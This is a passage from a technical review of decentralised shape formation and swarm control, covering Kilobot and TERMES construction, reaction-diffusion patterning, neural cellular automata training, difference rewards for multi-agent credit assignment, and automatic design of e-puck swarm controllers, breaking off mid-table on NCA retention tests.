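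Scaffolding can avoid some of these refusals. Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2011), in *Distributed Multi-Robot Algorithms for the TERMES 3D Collective Construction System*, simulated ten robots building a tower and a two-lane staircase, with one lane for going up and one for going down. When the tower is complete, the robots remove the staircase layer by layer from the top.

According to the Wyss Institute's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman*, the robots can recover from some unexpected changes during construction, and if one breaks down, it does not affect the others. The proof, however, assumes that the rule produced every intermediate structure. If someone removes a brick from the middle of a finished row, the robots cannot replace it, because the new brick would have to go between two others.

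### A pattern without a picture

In *Morphogenesis in Robot Swarms*, Slavkov, Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues (2018) ran a reaction-diffusion system on about 300 Kilobots, with no picture, seeds or coordinates. Alan Turing proposed this mechanism in 1952 to explain how patterns form in embryos. Each robot stores the amounts of two imaginary chemicals, an activator u and an inhibitor v, and sends both numbers to its neighbours. The activator increases production of both chemicals, while the inhibitor suppresses the activator and spreads faster. A spot therefore grows where u happens to be high, and the inhibitor spreading from it prevents other spots from forming nearby.

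At each step, a robot updates its two numbers as follows:

u ← u + Δt · [160 · (p − 0.03u) + 0.5 · Σ(uⱼ − u)]

v ← v + Δt · [160 · (q − 0.06v) + 10 · Σ(vⱼ − v)]

The sums run over the robot's neighbours, and Δt is 0.00005. Activator production is p = 0.08u − 0.08v + 0.03, and inhibitor production is q = 0.1u − 0.12, each kept between zero and a fixed maximum. The factors 0.5 and 10 make the inhibitor spread 20 times as fast as the activator. If every robot had u = 2.28 and v = 1.8, u and v would stay constant. But the robots start with random values, and the differences grow into spots, where u is above 4.

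After about ten minutes, when the spots are stable, the robots begin to move. A robot sets off if it is on the edge of the swarm, away from any spot, and none of its neighbours is moving. It classifies itself as on the edge if it has clearly fewer neighbours than its neighbours have on average. It then follows the edge until it comes close to a spot, where it stops. Robots accumulate around the spots and form tentacles. As a tentacle grows, its spot shifts to the new robots at the tip. If the spot stayed with the original robots, later arrivals would cover it, and the robots after them would move past without stopping.

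All nine runs that started from a disc grew tentacles, in about three hours each. Five formed a four-armed cross, but the swarms later took less regular shapes. A swarm of only 110 robots grew three tentacles and looked like a letter T. In three control runs, the robots moved by the same rules but kept their random starting values, and no such shapes grew.

The designer gets a family of shapes because the numbers in the equations fix the spacing between spots, but not how many there are or where they form. A smaller swarm has room for fewer spots. Their positions depend on the random starting values and on the outline of the swarm, which changes as the tentacles grow. Slavkov and colleagues tracked how far each outline departed from a circle and how jagged it was. By these two measures, the swarms passed through a region of regular shapes and then drifted within a region of irregular ones.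 Five of the nine runs produced a cross, but it did not last. So the target the swarms held was roughly "a swarm with well-spaced tentacles".

The damage tests fit this description:

- When the researchers removed the robots of one tentacle but left part of its spot, the tentacle grew back with a small dent.
- When they removed two tentacles along with their entire spots, neither grew back. Robots on the newly exposed edge moved to the two remaining tentacles, which grew longer.
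- When they cut the swarm in half and left the halves close together, the halves merged into one swarm again.

There were only a few such tests, so they show what the swarm can do but not how reliably. Even the successful repairs restored a shape of the same kind, not necessarily the original shape. A planarian that loses its head regrows a head, whereas this swarm has no record of which tentacle is missing.

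In the work of Divband Soorati and colleagues, the designer can use light to choose roughly where a shape grows, but not its exact outline. Their Kilobots act as the leaves of a plant and collect a virtual resource in proportion to the light they measure. The group shares this resource, which determines where it grows and where it shrinks. When the light changes, the group discards old branches and grows new ones. It also regrows branches that someone cuts off.

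### Robots that sense only their neighbours

A swarm can also form a chosen shape with no picture, seeds or messages. Coppola and colleagues' list of permitted neighbourhoods, introduced above as puzzle pieces, also determines when a robot moves. A robot stays still if its neighbourhood is on the list and otherwise makes a random safe move, if it has one. A move is safe if it leads to a free place within sensor range and keeps the robot and its former neighbours connected.

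The robots are identical and have no memory, leader or global position. Coppola and colleagues prove that such robots can always reach the target under these assumptions:

- The robots start as one connected group on a plane, and there are exactly as many as the pattern needs.
- They share a common direction, such as north.
- They sense the relative positions of nearby robots, and whether any of those robots is moving.
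- Only one robot in the swarm moves at a time.
- The target is the only arrangement in which no robot can move, counting robots that have no safe move.
- The neighbourhoods meet some further conditions, which a computer can check without simulating the swarm.

Because the target is the only arrangement at rest, at least one robot can move in every other arrangement. But the swarm could still cycle through the same few wrong arrangements forever. The further conditions ensure that some robot can always leave its neighbours without splitting the group and travel round the outside to any open place. When it arrives next to a settled robot, the settled robot's neighbourhood changes, which frees it to move. The swarm can therefore reach the target from any arrangement. If the robots move at random, the swarm will eventually reach the target, but the proof puts no limit on how long this takes.

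Coppola and colleagues simulated triangles of four and nine robots and a hexagon of six, 100 times each, and the basic rule always produced the target shape. Forbidding some moves made the triangles form much faster. However, as the analysis had predicted, the hexagon never formed under two of the stricter rules, because the robots could no longer get into all the neighbourhoods it required.

As the swarm grows, it becomes harder to show that the target is the only arrangement at rest, but not to check the conditions on movement. With nine robots and nine neighbourhoods in which a robot stays put, there are 24,310 combinations. With 20 of each there are about 69 billion, although simple tests eliminate many of them. The proof covers repair after any rearrangement that leaves the robots connected, but not after the loss of a robot, because the swarm would then have too few robots for the target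 shape.

### Choice, guarantees and hidden central information

| Method | Shapes available | Guarantee | Repair | Information supplied centrally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture in every Kilobot | Most flat shapes without holes | Proof for idealised robots | Stuck or pushed robots during assembly | Picture and four seeds |
| TERMES | Structures that the compiler accepts | Proof of completion for any number of robots | Some changes during construction | Compiled map and marked first brick |
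| Reaction-diffusion | A family of shapes with tentacles | None | Some lost tentacles, and a swarm cut in half | Settings chosen in advance |
| Permitted neighbourhoods | Patterns that pass the checks | Proof without a time limit | Rearrangement, but not lost robots | List of neighbourhoods and a common direction |

No robot is in charge in these systems, but someone who knew the whole shape did part of the work beforehand. Slavkov and colleagues call the picture-based method top-down for this reason, and argue that it limits how well the swarm can adapt. That criticism seems fair for the coordinates, since every robot's position ultimately depends on four seeds. The picture is less of a weakness, because every robot has its own copy and losing one does little harm. The robots also need some description of the shape to build the one the designer chose.

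Physical connections between robots can replace some of this information. *Scalable Plug and Play Robotic Fabrics Based on Kilobot Modules* describes earlier work in which springs joined up to 49 Kilobots into a single body. The robots corrected deformations they could detect locally, and larger bodies moved more accurately than smaller ones. But the robots needed position data from outside to follow a curved path.

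Even the reaction-diffusion swarm depended on a search by people who could see the result. Slavkov and colleagues had no way to calculate the right settings for the equations from the shape they wanted, so before the experiments they ran 122 simulations of 1,000 robots each and kept the settings that worked. Settings that produced stripes did not work, for example, because too many of the robots on the edge had high values of u and could not move.

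## Training a cellular automaton on a target picture

Slavkov's team had to find their swarm's settings by trial and error. If the local update rule is a small neural network, a designer can instead calculate how to adjust it. Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues did this in *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020) for small pictures, such as a 40-by-40-cell lizard emoji that grows from a single seed cell.

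### One step of the rule

Each cell stores 16 numbers, called channels. Four are visible: red, green, blue and alpha, which is opacity. The other twelve are hidden channels. They have no fixed meaning, and the cells can use them as memory or as signals to their neighbours. At every step, each cell goes through the same four operations:

1. Three fixed filters collect information from the three-by-three block around the cell. The identity filter copies the cell's own 16 numbers. For each channel, the horizontal Sobel filter subtracts the column on the left from the column on the right, counting the middle row double. The vertical Sobel filter does the same with the rows above and below. This gives 48 inputs.
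2. A network turns the 48 inputs into 128 intermediate values, replaces the negative ones with zero, and combines the rest into 16 proposed changes, one per channel.
3. A random update mask decides, with probability one half, whether the cell adds these changes to its state or skips the step.
4. A living mask sets all 16 numbers to zero unless some cell in the block had an alpha above 0.1 before the update and some cell in it has one afterwards.

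If x is the cell's state and p its 48 inputs, the update is:

y = x + M · [W₂ · relu(W₁p + b₁) + b₂]

x ← g(x) · g(y) · y

Here M is the random mask, g is the living mask (each is 0 or 1), and "relu" replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts only W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂, which contain 48 × 128 + 128 + 128 × 16 + 16 = 8,336 parameters shared by every cell. The lizard's visible channels contain only 6,400 numbers, so the rule has enough parameters to hold a copy of the picture, though no cell stores an explicit copy the way a Kilobot does.

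Suppose the grid is blank except for a seed cell with an alpha of 1 and zeros in its other channels, as in CAX's recent reimplementation, *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*. For the cell to the right of the seed, the seed is in the middle of the left column of its 3×3 neighborhood, so the cell's horizontal Sobel value for alpha is −2. Its other 47 inputs are zero. Suppose also that one intermediate unit multiplies the −2 by −0.5 and outputs 1, while a second multiplies it by 0.5, gets −1 and outputs 0. If the first unit's output weights are 0.3 for alpha and 0.2 for green, and no other unit is active, the proposed change is a faint green. If the random mask lets the update through, the cell now has an alpha of 0.3. It passes the living mask because it is next to the seed.

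The cell to the left of the seed gets +2 instead of −2. The second unit is active there and the first is not, so the two sides can develop differently. A cell two places from the seed stays blank whatever the network outputs, because its block contained no live cell before the update. The picture can therefore spread by at most one cell per step.

*Self-Organising Textures* (2021) explains that the random mask is meant to keep the rule from depending on a clock that all cells share. The mask may also help training. Zuo and colleagues trained ten models with the mask and ten without it, then checked the picture after 96 steps. All ten models with the mask passed, but only three without it did. But when they retrained two of the failed configurations with smaller adjustments to the weights, all four attempts passed. The mask therefore made training more reliable at one setting, but it was not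 necessary.

### Passing the error back through every step

The training program runs the automaton for a random number of steps, usually between 64 and 96, and then compares its four visible channels with the target. The error is the squared difference averaged over all pixels and these channels. Because the number of steps varies, a rule cannot do well by producing the picture at only one step.

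The program then has to calculate how each parameter affected this error, which is complicated because the same parameters act in every cell at every step, and a change at one step affects all later steps. Backpropagation through time starts from the final error and calculates how much a small change in the preceding state would have changed it, then does the same for each earlier state back to the seed. It also calculates the parameters' direct effect at each step and adds up these effects.

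In a minimal example, the grid is a single number x, which starts at 1 and should equal 2 after two steps. The rule adds w · x to x at each step. With w = 0.1, x goes to 1.1 and then 1.21, so the squared error is about 0.62. A small increase in w raises the final value through both steps. The second step contributes 1.1 per unit of w, because x is 1.1 at that point. The first step raises x by 1 per unit of w, which the second step multiplies by 1.1. The total is 2.2, so the slope of the error with respect to w is 2 · (1.21 − 2) · 2.2, or about −3.5. Since the slope is negative, w should increase. Adding 0.05 × 3.5 brings w to about 0.27 and the final value to 1.62, which cuts the error to 0.14. Further rounds bring w to 0.414, where the final value is 2.

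Training an NCA repeats this for all 8,336 parameters over thousands of rounds. W₂ and b₂ start at zero, so at first the cells do not change. The main computational burden is memory, since the program must keep every intermediate state for the backward pass. In *A New Kind of Network?*, Spitznagel and Keuper (2026) found that training an NCA with about 19,000 parameters that ran for 32 steps took 14 times as much memory as training a conventional image network with 2.8 million parameters.

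### Three ways to choose the starting states

The error depends on which states the runs start from, and Mordvintsev's team used three recipes.

The first, "grow", starts every run from the seed. The objective requires only that the picture be there between 64 and 96 steps later, and doesn't cover step 97 or any other starting state. The one-number rule above has the same weakness. With w = 0.414, x is 2 after two steps as required, but it is 4 after four steps and 32 after ten. Mordvintsev and colleagues report that some of their "grow" patterns explode and some decay, while others happen to be almost stable. In tests by Zuo and colleagues, most of these patterns lost the picture in the long run.

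Training with much longer runs would take more memory for every added step. The "persist" recipe avoids this with a pool of 1,024 states, all initially seeds. In each round, the program draws a small batch, say eight states, and substitutes a fresh seed for the state with the largest error. It runs the automaton from all eight, adjusts the parameters and puts the final states back in the pool. A state that is drawn several times goes through hundreds of steps, but the program passes the error back through only the latest 64 to 96. The fresh seed ensures that the rule still has to grow the picture from scratch.

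In the one-number case, this is like requiring x to end at 2 whether it starts at 1 or at 2. No value of w does both, but adding a constant b to the rule makes it possible. With w = −1 and b = 2, x jumps to 2 and stays there. The pool similarly pushes the network towards rules that stop changing the picture once it is complete, but only for states that the automaton itself has produced. These don't include states damaged from outside, although Mordvintsev and colleagues found that "persist" models often repair some damage anyway.

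The third recipe, "regenerate", also erases a disc of cells from some of the states before running them. Zuo's team did this to half of the batch. The target now includes restoring the whole picture within 64 to 96 steps of losing a disc. The recipe does not include other kinds of damage, such as noise in the hidden channels, a foreign patch of cells or a cell that runs a different rule, so any resistance to those is a side effect.

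### The hidden channels are not part of the specification

Cells need hidden channels because colour alone often does not indicate their position. Two cells in the lizard's green body may have neighbours with identical colours, even though one has to help rebuild a leg and the other the tail. The designer does not know in advance which internal signals would distinguish them, so the objective does not constrain the hidden channels, and training finds signals that work.

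For a picture of 40 by 40 cells, 19,200 of the 25,600 numbers in the state have no target. Kvalsund and Stovold (2026) point out in *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata* that infinitely many attractors could therefore fit the same picture. They trained three lizard models with the pool and damage, varying only the random numbers that training started from. To simplify the analysis, they switched off the random update mask.

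All three models kept the lizard, but none came to rest. One followed a tiny closed cycle, and the other two seemed to follow more complicated oscillations that never exactly repeat. The movements were too small to spoil the picture, so an observer who looked only at the lizard would probably have mistaken all three for fixed points.

Kvalsund and Stovold then erased discs from two of the models. The lizard always came back, but the internal state did not always return to the original cycle. In one model, some runs settled into a second cycle at a distance of 0.6 from the first, whereas a run that did return ended up within 0.0009 of it. Because the model normally converges quickly, they doubt that these runs were still returning to the first cycle. They suggest that the second cycle is either a separate attractor or a stable motion within the first one's basin. In either case, a test that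 compares pictures would show a complete repair, even though the cells are in a different state and might react differently to the next disturbance.

This is only one picture, and the dynamics could differ with the random mask on, but the basic problem applies to any NCA whose objective covers only the visible channels. Some training setups penalize hidden numbers outside the range from −1 to 1, which keeps them from growing without limit but still allows many internal solutions. *Visualising the Attractor Landscape of Neural Cellular Automata*, by Stovold, Kvalsund and colleagues (2026), also describes the difficulty of interpreting what NCAs have learnt as a trade-off for being able to train them.

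### A compass in every cell

The Sobel filters give the cells a shared compass, like the one the robots in Coppola's swarm have. "Right minus left" means the same direction in every cell, and the cells did not have to work that direction out for themselves. Google Research's *Isotropic Neural Cellular Automata* notes that turning the grid by 180 degrees would reverse the sign of every Sobel value. If someone rotates a finished lizard without rotating the filters, the cells cannot maintain it. Mordvintsev, Randazzo and Fouts (2022), in *Growing Isotropic Neural Cellular Automata*, compare this to an animal that can grow, or even exist, only when facing north. They conclude that the original model was not fully self-organizing.

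Their isotropic version replaces both Sobel filters with a single Laplacian filter, which compares a cell with the average of its neighbours:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | −12 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the earlier example, the cells to the left and right of the seed and those above and below it now all get +2 for alpha. Identical inputs produce identical proposed changes, so something else must break the symmetry before a lizard can grow.

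One option is a seed of three differently coloured points that do not lie on a line. The lizard then grows in the same orientation as the seed, and is mirrored if the seed is mirrored. The other option keeps a single seed and relies on the random update mask. Because the lizard's orientation is then unpredictable, the program compares the result with every rotation and reflection of the target and uses the smallest error. The trained model produces a lizard with a different orientation on each run.

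To check that the symmetry breaking depended on the random mask, the team switched the mask off. They expected a symmetrical pattern, but after 100 to 150 steps an incomplete, unstable lizard began to form. The cause was rounding. A computer can get very slightly different sums when it adds the same numbers in a different order, and the rule amplified these differences. When the team switched to arithmetic without this flaw, the pattern stayed symmetrical and disappeared after about 700 steps.

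Dropping the compass also made training harder. A lizard turned by 180 degrees overlaps fairly well with the original, and training got stuck on a ghostly shape with no clear difference between head and tail. The designers fixed this by adding a channel to the target, with a value of −0.5 in the upper half of the picture and +0.5 in the lower half. In effect, they had to specify one of the channels that the original method leaves free. A heart needed a further channel with a pattern of rings.

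Randazzo, Mordvintsev and Fouts (2023), in *Growing Steerable Neural Cellular Automata*, keep the Sobel filters but let each cell turn its own compass. In one version, a cell stores an angle θ, which the update rule can change. If gₓ and g_y are the two Sobel values for a channel, the network receives these instead:

pₓ = gₓ cos θ + g_y sin θ

p_y = g_y cos θ − gₓ sin θ

In the steerable version, once a cell has settled on an "up", its "right" is also fixed, on the same side of "up" for every cell. Two seed points are therefore enough instead of three, and a model with a single seed never produces mirror images. Training a stable lizard took 10,000 rounds, compared with 30,000 for the isotropic version. The cells share a handedness but no common direction, which seems a reasonable compromise, since many biological molecules are also left- or right-handed.

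Single-seed lizards of both kinds can rotate slowly after they have formed. The error is the same for every orientation, so turning does not increase it. A designer who wants the lizard to stay still has to include that in the objective.

### The method in 2026

Spitznagel and Keuper's review describes NCA research as still in its basic phase and far from affecting practical computer vision. Researchers have trained NCAs to produce textures, classify images and predict video frames, but these NCAs perform worse than conventional networks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, their best NCA classified 73 percent correctly, while conventional networks reach up to 99.5 percent.

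Larger pictures are also difficult because they need more cells and more steps. Training on a 256-by-256 picture took 14.3 gigabytes of memory, and training on a 512-by-512 picture did not fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. One solution is to run the automaton on a compressed version of the picture, which a separate, previously trained network then expands. This cut the memory for the 256-by-256 picture to about 0.5 gigabytes and made 1,024-by-1,024 pictures possible. However, the cells no longer produce the picture by themselves.

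Many newer NCAs also train the filters instead of fixing them. In Spitznagel and Keuper's comparison, which used five emojis, trained three-by-three filters drew better pictures than Sobel filters but repaired only 59 percent of the damage, compared with 85 percent. Adding filters that reach four cells away raised the repaired share to 98 percent. The network with those filters was about nine times the size of the Sobel one, but size alone probably does not explain the improvement, since a slightly larger network that looked only at adjacent cells repaired 86 percent. A wider neighbourhood seems to make repair easier, but it also makes the rule less local.

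## Rewarding individual agents for a group goal

Training on a picture works because the designer knows what every cell should look like. For many group goals, such as having robots watch as many sites as possible or contain a fire, the designer has no such picture and may not care which robot does what. The designer can often still write down a score G for the whole group. Each agent (a robot or program that chooses its own actions) can then learn by trying different actions and coming to prefer those that brought higher rewards. The difficulty is deriving each agent's reward from G.

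### Three rewards for the same score

Suppose three robots can each stand at site A, B or C, and G is the number of sites with at least one robot. Two robots are at A and one is at B, so G is 2. If one of the robots at A moved to C, G would be 3. That robot's reward determines whether it has a reason to move.

A selfish reward could pay a robot 1 if its own site is covered. A team reward pays every robot G. The difference reward pays robot i the amount Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ, where G₋ᵢ is the score the group would have without robot i. The duplicate robot at A would receive:

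| Reward | If it stays at A | If it moves to C |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish: "my site is covered" | 1 | 1 |
| Team: G | 2 | 3 |
| Difference: G − G₋ᵢ | 2 − 2 = 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

Under the selfish reward, the robot has no reason to move, since its site is covered wherever it stands. The other two rewards favour C. The robot at B already has a difference reward of 1 and would lose it by joining the others at A.

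Both robots at A have a difference reward of 0, even though one of them should stay. If they follow the same deterministic rule, they will both move to C and again receive 0. This is the problem of identical parts, and some randomness in their choices solves it here too.

### Alignment and noise

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call the difference reward the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be had he never lived. The reward is aligned with G because robot i has no influence on G₋ᵢ. If only robot i changes its action, Dᵢ and G change by the same amount, so any change that raises Dᵢ also raises G. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, point out that this works for any subtracted term that does not depend on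 the agent's action. For example, the designer could subtract the score with the agent held in a default position instead of removed.

The argument covers changes by one agent at a time, so a group can still get stuck when improving the score requires several agents to change together. If a crate takes two robots to push and neither is there, a robot that goes alone earns 0, the same as if it stayed away. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) mentions a variant called D++ that adds imagined copies of an agent and measures how the score would change. With one imagined copy, the first robot to reach the crate would get credit for going.

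The team reward is also aligned with G, but it is much noisier. Suppose 100 robots each choose one of 100 sites at random. The number of covered sites has a standard deviation of about 3, while a single robot's choice can change it by at most 1. With 10,000 robots and 10,000 sites, the standard deviation is about 31, and a robot's effect is still at most 1. A robot would need very many rounds to detect that effect. The difference reward is 1 if the robot is alone at its site and 0 otherwise, however large the group.

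Wolpert and colleagues compared the three kinds of reward in a simulation based on the El Farol bar problem. Each week, 168 agents each picked one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors added a score of x · e^(−x/6) to G. This score is highest at six visitors because people enjoy neither an empty bar nor a packed one. The selfish reward divided each night's score equally among that night's visitors.

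With so many agents, the best arrangement puts six visitors on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. In a typical run, the difference reward had produced exactly this arrangement after 2,000 weeks, and the average score was 13.05. The team reward had reached a score of 6.01. The selfish reward had spread the visitors fairly evenly over the week, about 24 a night, for a score of 3.25.

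Although the selfish shares add up to G, they lead agents to overcrowd every night. A visitor's share is e^(−x/6), which is always larger on an emptier night, so agents keep leaving fuller nights for emptier ones until all are overcrowded. Under the difference reward, a seventh visitor to a good night receives about −0.03, because 7e^(−7/6) is slightly less than 6e^(−1). A visitor to the packed night receives about 0, because one more person among 132 makes practically no difference, so the agents there stay. The team reward eventually led to the best arrangement, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward.

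### What an agent has to know

Computing Dᵢ can take less information than computing G. In the bar problem, an agent needs to know only the attendance on its own night, because the other nights contribute equally to G and G₋ᵢ and cancel out, while computing G requires the attendance on all seven nights. Likewise, a robot at site A only has to see whether another robot is there, so no central observer is necessary in such cases.

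This is possible because G is a sum of separate parts and each agent affects only one of them directly. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* acknowledges that this is an approximation even in the bar problem, since an agent's choice this week slightly affects what the others learn and do later.

In a wildfire, an action's effects spread. Working out what would have happened without the action requires either a formula for G or a simulator that can return to an earlier moment and rerun events without each agent in turn. Neither is available for a real fire, so many methods train a critic, a neural network that estimates how good each action is for the team. The critic in *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has access to the observations and actions of all agents.

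This approach thus brings back the central observer, but only during training. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations, just as a TERMES robot builds alone from a map that a compiler made. If the goal later changes, the agents generally cannot work out new rewards for themselves.

### Exact and learned credit

Moghaddasi tested how well a critic can replace the exact calculation. In the simulation, four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a fire on a 64-by-64 grid. The program can save any moment and replay it with the same random events, so it can calculate an agent's exact difference reward for one step, which is how much burning the agent prevented by treating the ground. An agent that only repeats a teammate's treatment receives 0, like the duplicate robot at A.

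Moghaddasi trained the agents with the same learning algorithm and four kinds of feedback. Damage, measured as how long each cell burned, capped and averaged over the map, was 26.6 percent with the team reward and 20.9 percent with the difference reward. A local reward, which counted the cells that an agent treated in or beside the fire, did worse than the difference reward in all eight pairs of runs, perhaps partly because two agents that treat the same cell both receive credit for it. Using a critic to assign credit did no better than the team reward.

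The critics predicted the team's results well, accounting for about 90 percent of the variation, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. A critic can predict a fire's outcome well and still misestimate the effect of one agent's action, because chance events can affect the fire far more than that action does. The critics also ranked actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, even though these have different abilities. Moghaddasi could not establish whether the rankings were correct, because even 256 replays of each action left too much noise.

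The result agrees with a 2025 study by Castellini and colleagues, in which exact difference rewards also outperformed this type of critic, but it comes from only one simulated task. Some substitutes for the exact calculation don't need a critic. *COSAC* (2026) uses a single batch of team runs to estimate credit for agents that act in sequence, and *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) removes one AI agent at a time from a collaborating team.

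### One controller for the whole swarm

Designers of real robot swarms often avoid the credit problem by giving every robot the same controller, so they do not need to know which robot helped. A program changes the controller in all the robots at once, simulates the swarm, and keeps the change if G improves. *AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015) describes two such methods for the e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot.

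EvoStick evolves a neural network that turns 24 sensor values directly into the speeds of the two wheels. The network has 50 adjustable numbers. The method starts with 100 random networks and simulates each one ten times. It keeps the best 20, fills the other 80 places with randomly altered copies of them, and repeats.

Chocolate instead assembles a controller from 12 modules that people wrote in advance. Six are behaviours: explore, stop, move towards light, move away from light, approach neighbours and avoid neighbours. The other six are conditions for switching between behaviours, such as a black floor or a certain number of neighbours. A controller can have up to four states, each with one behaviour and up to four outgoing transitions. In one two-state example, a robot approaches its neighbours until it is on a black floor, then stops. At each later step, it starts moving again if the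 floor is grey, or otherwise with probability 0.25.

Chocolate chooses among controllers by simulating many candidates from the same series of random starting positions and dropping any that are clearly worse than another. It then generates new candidates similar to the survivors and tests them the same way.

### From simulation to robots

Both methods use simulation because they need many thousands of trials. In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) tested how well the resulting controllers work on robots. They compared Chocolate with EvoStick and several more advanced methods for evolving neural networks. The five missions included foraging, gathering in a shelter and passing through a gate in the right direction. Each method produced ten controllers per mission, using 200,000 simulations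 for each, and the researchers ran them all on 20 e-puck robots.

In simulation, the evolved networks did about as well as Chocolate, and sometimes better. On the robots, they did at best slightly better than a random walk. Chocolate's performance also fell, but much less, and its controllers still performed the missions satisfactorily. The advanced evolutionary methods had no advantage over EvoStick.

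The random walk performed about the same in simulation and in reality, so a poor simulator does not fully explain the drop. Hasselmann and colleagues attribute it to overfitting, because the networks had adapted to details of the simulator that are different in reality. For example, simulated robots slide along walls and past each other, while real ones get stuck. Real robots also differ slightly from one another, which disrupted the orderly circular paths that some networks relied on. A network with 50 free parameters can fit such details more easily than a controller made of a few fixed modules.

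An experiment with human designers supports this explanation. Francesca and colleagues gave five researchers four hours per task to program robots for tasks that the researchers' colleagues had invented. To their surprise, the researchers did better when they had to use the modules than when they could write any code they liked. The 12 modules came from Chocolate's predecessor, and Chocolate uses the same ones with a stronger search. The researchers who used the modules did better than the predecessor but worse than Chocolate.

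Still, these comparisons do not show that having fewer choices is the whole reason, because the modules also contain human knowledge. For example, all the behaviours except "stop" include obstacle avoidance, which probably helps robots that tend to get stuck against walls. An equally small set of badly chosen modules might not transfer any better than a network.

Moving a controller to a different robot causes a similar problem, even within simulation. Kegeleirs, Garzón Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms*, used the e-puck and the Mercator, a robot about three times as large with equivalent sensors. In simulation, EvoStick's controllers performed better than Chocolate's on the robot they were designed for, but worse when moved to the other robot. Running the design method again for the new robot worked better than transferring the finished controller.

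All the methods in Hasselmann's comparison already added noise to the simulation, which is a standard remedy. Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2023) go further in *Simulate Less, Expect More* by making the simulated robots deliberately worse than the real ones, with poorer sensors and less reliable movement. A behaviour that works under those conditions should also work in reality. They used this approach to get real robots to circle together, which is called milling. Each robot steers one way if it sees another robot and the other way if it does not. The researchers first mapped which simulated conditions, such as the number of robots, led to milling, and used the map to plan the real experiments. The method seems most useful for such simple rules, because a more complicated controller could overfit to a harsh simulator too.

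Most of these tests took place in small walled arenas. In *Designing robot swarms*, Garzón Ramos and Hauert (2024) write that getting large swarms to work outside the laboratory is an unsolved problem, because the robots would also have to deal with people, animals, other machines and regulations.

### Showing the goal instead of scoring it

Even a good search needs a score to optimize, and writing one takes expertise. In *Show me what you want*, Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues (2023) let the user place 20 robots where they should end up. Their method, Demo-Cho, infers a score from five such demonstrations and passes it to Chocolate, which runs the search.

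Demo-Cho describes each arrangement by the robots' distances to the black and white patches on the floor and to their nearest neighbours. It converts a distance x into 10^(−2x/d), where d is the diameter of the arena, so a robot at a landmark gets 1 and a robot half the arena away gets 0.1. The score is a weighted sum of these numbers. Demo-Cho finds the weights as follows:

1. Start with a random controller and record where the robots end up.
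2. Choose weights that best separate the demonstrations from the results of all controllers so far.
3. Have Chocolate design a controller that maximises the new score, and record where its robots end up.
4. Return to step 2, for 50 rounds in total.

The researchers tested this on four missions. In the first, the robots had to gather on a black patch. The second was similar but added a white patch and a light as landmarks. In the third, the robots had to gather in a shelter with walls on three sides, and in the fourth, they had to spread out while avoiding three black patches. For comparison, Chocolate and EvoStick received the original score for each mission. Each method designed ten controllers per mission.

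In simulation, Demo-Cho matched Chocolate and EvoStick on all four missions by the original scores, although it never received those scores. On 20 real e-pucks, all three methods did worse than in simulation. They performed similarly on every mission except the second, where Demo-Cho and Chocolate both beat EvoStick. Learning from demonstrations therefore did not seem to make the move to real robots harder. However, Demo-Cho used 50 times as many simulations as each of the other methods because it ran a full design process in every round.

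The inferred scores were not always what the user would have written. For the first mission, closeness to the black patch had the largest weights, as expected. But for the fourth, the score rewarded having a robot close to each forbidden patch and slightly penalised having several more nearby. The robots mostly spread out well anyway, even though the score did not match the intended goal. The choice of measurements also limits what a user can ask for. On a plain floor, distances to the nearest neighbour cannot distinguish an evenly spaced line from an evenly spaced ring.

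Final positions cannot express a goal such as "keep moving at this speed". Kraus and Kuckling (2026), in *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms*, therefore recorded people steering a simulated swarm of three robots for 51 seconds at a time. They trained a discriminator network to distinguish these demonstrations from imitations using measurements of the whole swarm, such as its average speed and spread. Alongside it, they trained a second network that controlled each robot from that robot's own sensors and received a higher reward when the discriminator classified its behaviour as a demonstration.

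The method worked well for standing still and for driving at full speed. It improved gathering somewhat and spreading out only slightly, and it failed at holding a set speed and at foraging. In the gathering demonstrations, the robots came together quickly and then stood still for most of the recording, so the imitators mainly learned to stand still. In foraging, people performed so much better than the controller that the discriminator could always distinguish the imitation from the demonstrations, so small improvements did not increase the controller's reward.

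Kraus and Kuckling then ran the controllers on three real robots for every mission except foraging, and the behaviours were still recognisable. They differed from simulation mainly because the real robots ran a safety program, not included in the simulation, that stopped them and turned them away from obstacles. It kept the robots farther apart when they were supposed to gather and slowed them when they were supposed to drive at full speed. But the real robots held a set speed better than the simulated ones, apparently because of the same safety program.

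## Testing whether the target is retained and repaired

A robot controller that scores well in simulation can fail on real robots because the conditions differ, but a trained cellular automaton can fail even under its training conditions if it runs for longer. Training compares the picture with the target after 64 to 96 steps, while the finished rule may run for thousands. A low error at step 96 shows that the system reaches its target, but retention and repair must be tested separately.

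### Thirty models that passed the same test

In September 2026, Zuo and colleagues compared thirty NCAs that grow a flower or a heart. Ten were trained with each of three recipes. "Grow" trains only from the seed, "persist" adds the automaton's own earlier states, and "regenerate" also damages some of those states. A model passed if its average squared error was below 0.02 at step 96. All thirty passed, most of them easily.

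The researchers then ran the models to step 4,096 and counted a model as off target if its error exceeded 0.15. By then, eight of the ten grow models were off target, while all twenty of the persist and regenerate models were still on target. The table gives median errors and average repair scores, with the flower first and the heart second.

| Recipe | Error at step 96 | Error at step 4,096 | Still on target | Damage repaired |
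|---|---|---|---|---|
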